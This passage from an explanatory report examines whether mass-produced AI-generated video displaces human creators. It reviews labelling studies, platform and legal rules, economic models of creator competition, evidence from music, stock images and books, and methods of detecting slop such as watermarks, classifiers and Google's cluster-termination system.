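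Other studies find little or no loss from labels. The research review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that labels stating only that AI made something had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that none of the four kinds of label tested on video ads made the ads perform worse. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure raised engagement even though people thought less of the videos' quality.

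Stanusch and colleagues also found no significant difference in engagement between the labelled and unlabelled AI videos in their TikTok searches, but their sample was far too small to detect a 7% gap. Their first collection had about 75 labelled AI videos and 105 unlabelled ones. If videos commonly get seven times the typical number of likes, or a seventh of it, a sample of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 45% or more. Detecting a 7% gap would take thousands of videos of each kind.

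Most of these results are consistent with a modest loss for creators whose viewers feel attached to them, and little or no loss for adverts and anonymous clips. But they all measure likes, comments or stated intentions. A viewer who doesn't press like may have watched just as long, so nobody can calculate the loss of views from these figures.

Labels can also affect the videos that don't carry them. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. The labels also made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labeled AI images. Viewers who get used to labels may assume an unlabeled video is real, which benefits operators who don't disclose their use of AI.

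### What platforms and the law require

The table gives the rules that four platforms had in August 2026, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026).

| Platform | What creators must label | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Photorealistic video that AI made or meaningfully altered | On or just below the video; for other AI videos, only in the description |
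| TikTok | Realistic-looking scenes or people that AI made or significantly edited | On the video |
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not still images | On the post or only in the description |
| X | Nothing | On the post |

All four also add some labels automatically. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that, from May 2026, its systems would label videos in which they detect significant photorealistic AI use. A creator can remove the label if it is wrong, unless YouTube's own tools made the video, the file's metadata marks it as fully AI-generated, or a YouTube reviewer applied the label.

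YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* exempts several kinds of content from disclosure, including animation, fantasy scenes such as a unicorn ride, AI-written scripts, and narration in a clone of the creator's own voice. A code-drawn explainer with an AI script needs no disclosure, and neither, probably, does the ginger cat melodrama, since nobody would take it for a real event. YouTube wrote the rule to prevent deception, not to discourage low effort, so a careful documentary with one realistic AI scene needs a label but a thousand identical cartoons don't.

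YouTube also promises that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) takes this as evidence that labels alone don't change how platforms distribute rewards. But a labelled video could still lose reach, because the promise covers only what YouTube does with the label, and viewers may respond to it too. If they like the video less, a recommender that ranks on predicted responses will score it lower, even without a rule against AI. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose risk losing the video or their place in the payment programme.

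Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It also requires people and companies that use AI to make a deepfake to tell viewers so. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, but this exemption is unlikely to cover anyone who posts for money.

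The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 widen "real" to anything that could plausibly exist, and generally exclude content that defies the laws of nature. Viewers therefore don't have to be told that most fantasy slop is AI-generated, though the file should still contain the generator's hidden mark.

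A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to things like elections and public health, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this. Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that platforms are expected to use these labels but have no direct legal duty to do so.

China's Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI content and hidden labels in the file. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it.

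### How much goes unlabelled, and what viewers can filter

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms in late August 2026, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 of them closely. Among the posts found with the political and news words, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. Deepfakes found with words such as "aigenerated" had labels much more often, perhaps because people who use those words aren't trying to hide their use of AI.

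The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. That figure shouldn't be used in a view-for-view comparison, because search results favour posts that have already done well. The 33% figure is based on 43 posts, and the three coders marked content as AI only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

The researchers also tested the platforms with 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, which they had made with ten AI tools. They posted the files from an empty account and checked for automatic labels a day later. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 and X 7 of 17. Fifteen of the files carried hidden marks that free checking tools could read, so this was an easy test. Someone who removes the marks before posting would presumably get fewer labels.

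Automatic labelling seems to be improving. Creators had applied nearly all the TikTok labels that Stanusch and colleagues found in June 2025, but only 37% of those in the August 2026 sample. The two samples covered different topics, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites a 2025 Ipsos poll in which 79% of respondents across 30 countries thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI. Labels matter more if viewers can act on them. In November 2025 TikTok (2025) announced a test of a setting that lets viewers choose to see more or less AI content. Like TikTok's sliders for topics such as dance and sport, it changes how much of that content viewers see without removing it completely.

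eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* notes the obvious weakness, that the slider works only on videos that TikTok knows are AI-made. Suppose that 59 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-made, as in Kapwing's test, that TikTok recognises half of them, and that the lowest setting hides nine in ten of those. About 32 AI videos remain beside 41 human ones, so if TikTok fills the gaps with the same mix, the feed is still 44% AI. If TikTok recognised 90% of the AI videos, the same setting would bring the share down to about 21%.

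## Testing whether human creators lose views, income or leave

The AI share of a feed doesn't measure what human creators have lost, so researchers have built models to predict what happens when people and AI compete for the same viewers. The models' predictions differ, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about whether AI needs new human work and how a platform distributes rewards.

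### A contest for the same attention

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, adapted the Tullock contest, an economic model in which each player's share of a prize equals their share of the total effort. The players are human creators, who each decide how much content to make. A better video counts as several ordinary ones. AI also competes, but its output depends on how much human content there is to learn from:

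AI output = α × s^b

Here s is the total human content, α measures how efficiently the AI uses it, and b, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to more training data diminish. A creator who makes an amount x gets:

payoff = traffic × x ÷ (s + AI output) − cost of making x

Suppose ten equally skilled creators compete for £10,000 a month and each video costs £20 to make. Without AI, each does best by making 45 videos, which earn £1,000 and cost £900. If AI matches human output one for one (α and b are both 1), half the money goes to AI, so each creator cuts back to about 22 videos, earns £500 and makes a profit of £50 instead of £100. All ten creators stay, although their income has halved.

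Yao and colleagues call this kind of outcome symbiosis. They proved that when there are many creators and a lot of traffic, AI can reduce total human content by only a limited factor, however steeply it improves with more data. The limit depends on α and can allow a very large reduction. If α were 10, for example, the ten creators would share £909 a month instead of £10,000.

Nobody has a reason to leave the contest under the assumptions that making a small amount of content costs almost nothing and that creators have no fixed costs. If each creator also had to pay £90 a month for software and equipment, the £50 profit would not cover it. Three of the ten would leave, and the other seven would each make about £102 before paying the £90.

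AI output also falls when human creators cut back, but slop operators don't face this limit in the short run because their video models are already trained. Suppose instead that AI channels post the equivalent of 500 human videos a month, however many videos people make. The first human video would then earn slightly less than £20, which is less than it costs to make, so nobody would make any. Those 500 videos are only slightly more than the 450 that the ten creators used to make between them.

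In a second version of the model, any creator can switch to AI at no cost. The creators with the highest costs switch first. If the number of creators grows much faster than traffic, almost everyone switches and only the most efficient keep making their own work. In the simulations, the remaining human creators also earn more on average as AI improves, because the weaker ones have gone. A rise in their average income can therefore be a sign of displacement.

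*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models a contest between creators who use AI to build on each other's work. Because each creator's effort also helps rivals, everyone is tempted to make less of it, and under the Tullock rule some versions of the game have no stable outcome. The paper proposes that the platform reward each creator for the quality of their own work, regardless of how rivals do, and leave some attention unallocated when quality is low.

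### Whether AI needs human creators

Li (2024), a financial economist, reached a firmer conclusion in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, arguing that AI can't replace all human creators because it would then have nothing new to learn from. The argument borrows from a classic result about stock markets. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather any, and prices would stop reflecting it.

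In Li's model, each person either makes content at a cost C and gets a benefit R, or uses AI at a lower cost c and gets a benefit r(λ). The symbol λ is the fraction of people who make content, and r rises with λ because AI learns from their work. People switch to whichever option pays more until the two are equal:

R − C = r(λ) − c

If R = 10, C = 4 and c = 1, making content is worth 6, so the two options are equal when r(λ) is 7. If r rises in proportion to λ and reaches 10 when everyone creates, 70% of people make content. If AI were free, 60% would. Li writes that the human share falls as AI becomes more expensive, but the equation implies the reverse. If human work cost 9 instead of 4, only 20% would create. The proof shows that the human share stays above zero, but it doesn't rule out very large losses.

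The result depends on assuming that r(0) = 0, meaning that AI is useless if nobody makes anything new. But a trained model keeps working after people stop posting, and it can make a kitten melodrama without recent footage. If r(0) were 8 in the example, using AI would be worth 7 even with no human creators, and nobody would create. Li accepts that the conclusion may change if AI can learn directly from the physical world.

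How much fresh work AI needs probably varies by subject. Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?*, gave each topic a rate at which old content loses its value as training data. If content loses 10% of its value each round, a person who makes one video a round never gives the AI more than the equivalent of nine videos, so the AI's quality stays lower and the person can stay in business. If content never ages, the training data grows without limit and the AI closes the gap in quality, until the human creator finds new work unprofitable and leaves.

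This predicts that creators in news, sport and commentary will be displaced later than those in history and basic science. Kapwing found high shares of slop under history and science hashtags on TikTok, which fits the prediction, but low production costs would also explain those high shares.

### When rewards ignore how a video was made

Work that takes years to learn may disappear even if people keep posting, as Wenjun Cao argued in June 2026 in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*. Checking whether a piece of work involved real learning costs time. It is worth doing only if:

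reliability of the check × difference in value > cost of the check

As AI output improves, checks become less reliable, and at some point evaluators stop checking and pay the average value of the whole pool for every item. Suppose a careful video is worth 10 and costs 6 to make, while a quick one is worth 2. When 60% of videos are careful, the average is 6.8, so careful makers can carry on. When the careful share falls to 40%, the average is 5.2, which is less than a careful video costs to make. Careful makers start to leave, which lowers the average further.

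Cao puts content platforms in the last of four stages, where rewards depend on engagement and ignore origin. But a platform can ignore origin without giving every creator the average reward. A recommender that predicts watch time will still favour the careful video if people watch it for longer. The averaging argument fits best where viewers decide within a few seconds, as in trial viewing, because a careful video and a quick one can have equally good openings. It fits much less well for a 40-minute documentary with loyal subscribers.

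The argument is also about how people work, and it counts against a person who posts hasty AI videos. A platform could therefore lose much of its careful work while its number of human creators stayed the same.

### Paying creators for their training data

Lawmakers have proposed that AI companies pay the people whose work trained their models. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that such payments can leave creators with more money but fewer customers.

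Their model describes a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside images or other content from its own AI. Customers have different tastes, and they can either buy a creator's work, which may not suit them exactly, or instruct the AI to make what they want. The AI needs both creators' work as training data. If the platform doesn't pay for the data, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough to stop her leaving with her work, so it holds down the price of human content. If it shares AI revenue with creators, it can let her sales fall to nothing and she will still stay.

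The table shows the results of the paper's equations for one case. The creators' qualities are 0.6 and 0.8, creators receive half of revenue, taking part costs each creator 0.056 times their quality, and the AI is worth nothing before it trains on their work.

| Out of 100 customers | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from the weaker creator | 25 | 15 | 0 |
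| Buy from the stronger creator | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| Use the AI | 0 | 50 | 95 |
| Buy nothing | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker creator's income (before AI = 100) | 100 | 77 | 380 |

The AI is equally good and equally expensive in the last two columns, but the platform raises the price of human work from 0.45 to 0.75. The weaker creator then earns almost four times what she earned before AI, although nobody buys anything from her. Whether she has been displaced depends on whether displacement means losing audience or losing income.

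The model's result relies on the platform owning the AI, selling both human-made and AI-generated content, and setting the prices, much like a stock-photo site such as Shutterstock. Viewers of TikTok and YouTube Shorts pay nothing per video, and most slop comes from independent operators whose tools would keep working if any one creator left. The model would be more relevant if a platform filled its feed with its own generated videos and paid the creators whose work it had trained on.

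In another model, from *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026), a proposed payment scheme leads people to make more high-value content and raises the platform's profit, without the platform having to detect which videos are AI-made.

### How extra views dilute pay

Under some payment rules, human creators can lose income without losing any viewers. Suppose human creators get 100 million views a month, and AI channels that qualify for pay then attract 25 million. Some of those AI views add to total viewing, and the rest replace human views. The table assumes that every view brings in the same ad money.

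| AI views that replace human ones | Human views left | Human income lost, fixed fund | Human income lost, revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 90 million | 22% | 10% |
| All | 75 million | 25% | 25% |

In a fixed fund, each additional paid view lowers the rate for all the others, so human creators lose about a fifth of their income regardless of what viewers would otherwise have watched. Under a revenue share, they lose income only when viewers watch AI videos instead of theirs. YouTube pays for long videos through a revenue share. Its Shorts pool works like a revenue share if extra views bring in extra ad money, and like a fixed fund if they don't.

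Ordinary growth in the number of creators halved Hank Green's pay rate on TikTok's old Creator Fund. To dilute pay that much by themselves, AI channels would have needed to pass the payment thresholds and draw as many paid views as all the human creators combined.

Music streaming services usually pay from a pool too, and record companies raised the same complaint early. Yao and colleagues mention that Universal Music Group pulled its songs from TikTok in 2024 and claimed the platform was flooded with AI recordings that diluted human musicians' royalties.

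### What happened in music

Music has some of the best public data because Deezer, a French streaming service, has run software since 2025 that detects fully AI-generated tracks. It now receives nearly 90,000 of them a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). They account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts to collect royalties, and it doesn't pay for them. If 85% still holds, real listening to AI tracks is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

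AI music makes up a large share of Deezer's uploads and a tiny share of its streams, but these figures understate how well it would do on an ordinary video feed. Deezer removes AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so hardly anyone comes across them by accident. The two percentages also have different bases, since the upload share covers only new tracks and the stream share covers everything people play, including old albums. A fairer comparison would set the AI share of tracks delivered in one month against the AI share of those tracks' streams.

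People who arrive from other services have more exposure to AI music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Because one track is enough to count, this doesn't show that AI music is a large share of their listening. If each person had 500 tracks and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, 57% would have at least one even if only about one track in 600 was AI-made.

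In the survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Most respondents are listeners, so the result measures concern and is weak evidence of what artists earn. Deezer also cites a forecast that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, up to €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. CISAC, which represents authors' royalty societies, produced the forecast with the consultancy PMP Strategy, and no measured loss supports it yet.

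Estimates of AI use in music depend on definitions as much as those for video do. Euronews' *Une étude révèle que près de 40 % de la musique sortie* (2026) reports a study that found nearly 40% of the music released in July 2026 had used AI. That figure includes AI-assisted songs, so it isn't the share made by AI alone.

### Stock images, commissioned art and books

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from stock images. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large online marketplace that changed its rules in December 2022. The site began to let artists sell AI-made images if they labelled them, but it kept AI out of certain markets (Goldberg 2026, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*). Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare markets that AI entered with markets that it didn't, before and after the change.

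The study found that AI images substituted for other images and crowded out their production. Overall, the quality and variety of the images on sale and sold went up. Buyers gained, while some of the people who made images by other means produced less, which is displacement as this report defines it. Part of the gap in human output between the two groups of markets may come from artists who moved their effort into the protected markets, since each move lowers output in one group and raises it in the other.

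Stock images are a hard market for human creators because buyers search for a subject and rarely care who took the picture. The result therefore probably applies best to anonymous animation, background footage and faceless channels.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found the opposite for commissioned art. It compared anime-style art with other genres on one platform after an image model good at anime leaked. Prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, mainly because individuals with small budgets began to buy. The gains went largely to established artists, and the study rules out that newcomers using AI had taken over their share. Customers in this market choose an artist and wait for the work, so AI was mostly a tool for the artists they chose. The study also dates from 2023, when image models were much worse.

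Books are a closer comparison to video because anyone can upload them in bulk. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* shows that the monthly number of e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon told reporters that its own figures showed less growth but wouldn't share them, according to FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026).

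Detection software found AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025. That leaves at most about 150,000 books a month without detected AI text, roughly as many as in 2022 or slightly more. The number of human-written books therefore doesn't seem to have collapsed, but this is a rough calculation from two separate figures, and it doesn't measure authors' income.

Books containing AI text were worse on average, as measured by how much people read them. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute most of that difference to which authors use AI, not to the AI itself. Some of the added books were modestly good, and the researchers estimate that AI books raised the benefit readers got from the market by 7% in 2025. The authors those readers would otherwise have read could still have been worse off.

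Predictions about which genres AI will affect most can be wrong. FlowingData reports that researchers expected it to be romance, because romance sells so well, but nonfiction was affected most.

### What video creators report

There is no public equivalent of the stock-image study for video. YouTube and TikTok don't publish creators' views or earnings by category and year, so the evidence is mainly what individuals say. In October 2025 MrBeast worried publicly about the future effect of AI videos on people who make content for a living. Complaints about TikTok's old fund and YouTube's crackdown concern income already lost, but the causes were the fund's growing membership and YouTube's enforcement.

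A creator whose audience shrinks usually can't tell why. The platform's recommendation algorithm may have changed, a trend may have passed, or other people may have started making better videos. Changes in how a platform counts views can also look like a gain or loss of audience.

Many creators would report losing views even if AI had no effect. Suppose that one in five of the 3 million creators in YouTube's payment programme loses half their views in a typical year for reasons unrelated to AI. Then 600,000 people could truthfully report such a loss, and many of those losses would have happened while AI videos were spreading.

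Creators who leave are harder to count than those who complain, and people who never start are the hardest to count. The closest evidence is about employees, whereas most video creators work for themselves. Cao cites research in which employment fell 16% in relative terms among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI but held steady among experienced workers. This matches the expectation that newcomers will lose out first.

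The AI share of views sets an upper limit on the average loss, unless slop has also driven viewers off the platform. But an average loss of 10% could mean that one creator in ten has lost all their views.

### Better tools and loyal viewers

Human creators can use AI too, and some viewers want to watch a particular person. Both are good reasons to expect smaller losses, though each has a limit.

If AI halves the cost of a video for all ten creators in the contest, each makes 90 videos instead of 45, still spends £900 and still earns £1,000. Viewers get more videos, but the creators' profits don't change because they are competing for the same £10,000. A creator who adopts the tools before the others does better for a while, as some of the LinkedIn authors who took up AI may have done.

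Tools do help human creators when the competing AI videos come from other channels. In the example where AI channels post the equivalent of 500 videos regardless of what human creators do, human creators give up because a video that costs £20 to make earns just under £20. If their own tools cut that cost to £10, AI channels would have to post the equivalent of 1,000 videos to push them out.

*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* describes a simulation of a short-video platform. In it, creators who used AI to plan their campaigns earned more in gifts from viewers but did not get many more views, since each creator's share of views depended mainly on the platform's recommendations. The creators and viewers were simulated, so this is a prediction about real ones.

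Loyal viewers protect income more directly. A creator who gets half their income from ads and half from sponsors and members would lose 12.5% of the total if ad income fell by a quarter and the rest stayed the same. But people also subscribe to channels without a human creator in the usual sense. The 278 slop channels Kapwing identified had 221 million subscribers, and Chloe VS History has an audience even though its presenter doesn't exist.

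Viewers who are loyal to human work also need to know which work is human. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, points out that if audiences value human work, a credible way to prove a work's origin becomes economically important. Viewers who identify AI clips correctly about 62% of the time can't reliably act on that preference unless they already know the creator.

### Comparing cartoons with fitness

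A researcher could adapt the stock-image study to video by comparing a category full of AI videos with one that has hardly any. Kapwing found the most slop in children's videos on TikTok and almost none in fitness. The researcher would list human channels in each category that existed before AI videos became common, say in early 2024, and follow their views for several years.

The difference-in-differences method uses the change in fitness videos to estimate how cartoons would have changed without AI. These figures are invented.

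| Average monthly views per human channel | Before the flood | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's cartoons | 100,000 | 76,000 | −24% |
| Fitness | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10% |

If cartoon channels had followed the same path as fitness channels, they would have ended at 90,000 views. They ended at 76,000, so the estimated effect of the flood of AI-generated video is a drop of about 16%. Comparing cartoon channels' views before and after the flood would have given a drop of 24%.

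The estimate depends on the assumption that the two categories would have moved together without AI video. The researcher can test this on the years before AI video was common. If cartoons were already declining relative to fitness in 2021 and 2022, the estimate would wrongly attribute that older decline to AI. Events that affect only one category are harder to deal with. A change in the rules on advertising to children would lower cartoon creators' income at the same time as the influx of AI video, and a hit show could raise every cartoon channel's views.

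Operators also choose which categories to enter. If they pick growing categories, AI's arrival will coincide with rising views and the loss to human creators will look too small. If they pick categories that human creators are already leaving, the loss will look too large. The difference between these two categories comes largely from production costs, which reduces the problem.

AI videos might also affect fitness creators. Children's viewing has little to do with fitness videos, but people who watch history or science might spend less time on those subjects and on fitness if AI videos fill their feeds. The comparison would then miss any loss that the two categories share. Creators may also move between categories. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, human creators shifted to niche topics once AI became strong in popular ones. An animator who starts making exercise videos adds competition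 for fitness creators, which makes the gap between the categories look smaller.

The researcher should keep every channel on the original list, including those that stop posting, and record their actual later views. Dropping channels that quit would leave the successful ones and could make a damaged category look healthy, just as the survivors' average income rises in the contest model. A channel that has posted nothing for six months could count as having left. The researcher should count new human channels separately, because a list fixed in 2024 can't include people who would have started in 2026.

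Fixing the list early also keeps channels that later adopt AI in the human group, so the result includes any help the tools gave them. Classifying channels afterwards by how their videos look would move some of them into the AI group, and the human group would shrink even if no channel had lost viewers.

The way views are counted also changes. In March 2025, YouTube changed its public count of Shorts views, which raised the numbers most for categories that rely on Shorts. Watch time or engaged views would be better measures, and income better still, but outsiders would have to get those figures from creators. The creators who agree to share their account data may be the ones with a grievance, which could bias the sample.

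The number of channels matters less than the number of categories. Channels' audiences vary widely from year to year. If they typically grow or shrink by a factor of about 2.7, detecting a 10% effect takes roughly 1,600 channels in each group. But even a study of 100,000 channels would compare only two categories, and one unusual year for cartoons could produce the whole result. A better study would use all 20 categories Kapwing coded and check whether human channels lost more where the AI share was higher.

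Code-drawn video took off suddenly in late September 2026, and it competes with animation much more than with filmed demonstrations. If human-made animated explainers lost views in the following months while filmed lessons on the same subjects held steady, an older trend would be an unlikely cause. A few months may be too short to see creators quit, but long enough to see whether their views changed.

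## Detecting and removing mass-produced video

Removing AI slop as fast as operators post it would largely prevent it from displacing human creators, because a removed video uses up no trial viewers and takes no money from a shared pool. But YouTube doesn't ban AI-made video. It removes a video or channel for breaking some other rule, which for slop is usually the rule against spam and deceptive practices, so it needs evidence of how someone is posting as well as evidence that AI made the footage.

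### Judging videos, channels or networks

A platform can judge a single video, a whole channel, or a group of channels that seem to have the same operator. A mistake about a single video does the least harm, but one video gives little evidence of mass production. A cat cartoon looks much the same whether its maker posted one that month or a thousand. A channel has a history, including how often it posts and how much its videos resemble one another. A group of channels can provide even more evidence, such as the same script on five of them, but a wrong decision can delete everything several people have ever posted.

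Judging whole channels also changes which mistakes happen. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of human videos at random. A person with 100 videos then has a 63% chance of at least one flag and an 8% chance of three or more. If the platform acts only when it has flagged half of a channel's videos, random errors will almost never lead it to remove a human creator's channel. But real errors aren't random. A checker that mistakes one narrated slideshow for mass-produced video will probably make the same mistake with the next 99 by the same person, so the remaining errors affect particular kinds of creators.

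YouTube already handles spam mostly by removing whole channels. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports that in one quarter before spring 2025, YouTube removed 4.8 million channels, 87% of them for spam, misleading content and scams. Removing those channels also removed 54.2 million videos. YouTube removed another 9.5 million videos individually, only about 94,000 of them for spam.

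### Marks inside the file

Some AI generators mark their own output. Google's SynthID is a watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect but people don't notice. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that people can now ask Google's Gemini whether an image carries a SynthID watermark. C2PA, an industry coalition's standard, attaches a signed record of the tools used to make and edit a file.

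Finding a watermark or provenance data that marks a video as AI-made is good evidence that AI made at least part of it, but not finding either shows little. If 20 of every 100 videos are AI-made and 12 of those carry a readable mark, a platform that checks for marks will miss 8 AI-made videos among the other 88. Mathur, Liu and colleagues write in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* that malicious operators often use open-source generators that don't add these marks, or strip out the provenance data. Videos drawn by code also lack a video model's watermark, because no video model is involved.

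A documentary with one AI-generated shot can carry the same mark as a clip mass-produced from a template, so marks are more useful for labeling videos for viewers than for deciding which ones to remove.

### Software that recognises generated footage

A classifier learns from examples of real and generated video, then scores new videos. It works best on generators like those in its training examples, so its accuracy drops with each new generator until engineers collect examples of that generator's output. Mathur and colleagues had too few reliably identified examples to test their system properly on the latest generators, such as Sora and Kling. Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) attributes their frequent failure outside the laboratory mainly to a lack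 of examples whose origin is known.

Even a perfect classifier would only determine whether footage was AI-generated. It would flag a human creator's video for having a generated background but pass a video of a person reading a script written by a language model.

### Repeated scripts and pictures

Identical files are easy to match because software can compute a short code from each file, and copies have the same code. Videos made from a template differ from one another, so platforms compare their content instead. They can do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software calculates from text or pictures so that similar content gets similar numbers. Two scripts that tell the same story in different words have similar embeddings.

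Similarity alone is risky evidence of mass production on a large platform. YouTube receives over 20 million uploads a day, which makes about 200 trillion possible pairs. If unrelated videos matched by accident only once in a billion pairs, there would be 200,000 false matches a day. Many real matches are also legitimate. Two channels may cover the same news story or read the same old poem, and one company may publish a video in ten languages.

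Comparison works much better on a small group already under suspicion. Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, compared 622 transcripts from a set of political channels pair by pair, making about 193,000 comparisons. The Next Web's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* reports that two of the channels shared 304 script segments.

### Posting patterns

Automated operations may post faster than a person could, start uploading almost as soon as an account is created, or run many accounts on the same schedule. The Digital Forensic Research Lab studied 26 channels covering the war in Ukraine and other conflicts, and reported in *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* that eight of them stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

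If two unrelated people each post once a day at a random moment, the chance that their posts fall within five seconds of each other is about 1 in 8,600. The chance that this happens two days running is about 1 in 75 million, so repeated matches are strong evidence that the accounts are linked. But two strangers who both schedule their videos for 5 p.m. will match every day, and an agency that manages thirty real creators may upload all their videos from one office on one timetable.

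### Asking viewers

Constantin reported in June 2026 that YouTube had been testing surveys that ask viewers to help flag AI slop. One viewer's opinion is weak evidence, since Americans in the November 2026 test suspected about 62% of AI clips of being AI-generated, but also 36% of human ones.

Averaging viewers' answers helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. A platform that collected 50 answers per video and flagged those that more than half of viewers suspected were AI would then flag fewer than 2% of human videos and miss about 5% of AI videos. But viewers' mistakes probably aren't independent, since a smooth narrator or an odd-looking background will fool most people in the same way. The survey would therefore flag some human videos no matter how many people answered.

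Surveys are also vulnerable to organized campaigns. The Reddit users who wrote about mass reporting could use a survey against a human creator they wrongly suspected. But unlike the other signals, surveys can measure whether people enjoyed a video.

### Google's system for terminating clusters

In 2026 researchers at Google described the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), which combines several of these signals to look for groups of accounts that one operator probably controls. According to *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026), it terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels over six months on "a major Online Video Platform".

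Google has not confirmed that this platform is YouTube, though YouTube is the obvious candidate because Google owns it. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* advises readers to treat the work as published research, not as a confirmed account of how YouTube operates. The full paper by Mathur and colleagues omits the 130,000 figure, describes the system as "designed for" video platforms and says its results come from "test data".

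The system works in stages:

1. A detector groups accounts that appear to share an operator or an automated script. It uses Google's internal data on the accounts' technical infrastructure, their use of software interfaces, the timing of their activity, and metadata related to generative AI.

2. A content classifier tags videos that look synthetic, from their scripts and pictures. The system picks out groups that have both strong links between accounts and similar tagged content.

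3. A model condenses the evidence on each channel into a short text. The evidence includes frames, sound, transcripts, recurring words in titles and descriptions, the pace of uploads, and how soon the channel started posting.

4. A large language model reads that text and judges the channel. The paper gives Gemini 2.0 Flash as an example.

5. If the score is very high, the system acts without a person. It also clears channels that look authentic, and sends the doubtful ones to human reviewers.

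The researchers adapt the language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. This makes retraining quick enough to repeat when operators adopt a new generator. A second technique, which rewrites the model's instructions automatically, is even faster. The model checks for repetitive stories and inhuman posting rates rather than flaws in individual pixels, so better-looking footage alone should not defeat it.

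Because the system acts on clusters of channels, it mostly doesn't affect individuals who are trying out AI tools. It probably also misses a good deal of slop, since a successful operator may run only one channel.

The clusters were also small, averaging 2.6 channels each (130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters). If every cluster had at least two channels, at most about 1,700 could have had 20 or more. The networks that reporters find are much bigger, and so are some that Google's own investigators take down. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists a network of 110 channels, linked to Chile, that the company terminated in April. A pair of channels is much weaker evidence of coordination than a network of 110, and plenty of ordinary people run two.

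### How accurate the system is

Mathur and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the language model's automatic decisions on three kinds of content. Precision is the share of those decisions that were right, and recall is the share of the channels deserving a decision that received it.

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racy stories and similar, read by a synthetic voice | Violates the rules | 95% | 83% |
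| Racy stories and similar, read by a synthetic voice | Approved | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual AI content | Violates the rules | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual AI content | Approved | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore, a child-safety category | Approved | 72% | 95% |

For every 1,000 rule-breaking channels with synthetic voices, the model would catch 830 by itself and wrongly flag about 44 innocent ones. The worry with gore is missed violations, since 28 of every 100 channels that the model cleared should not have passed. The paper mainly covers impersonation, gore, scams and borderline sexual material. None of its categories includes kitten melodramas or narrated history, so the model's accuracy on the mass-produced video that competes with most human creators is unknown.

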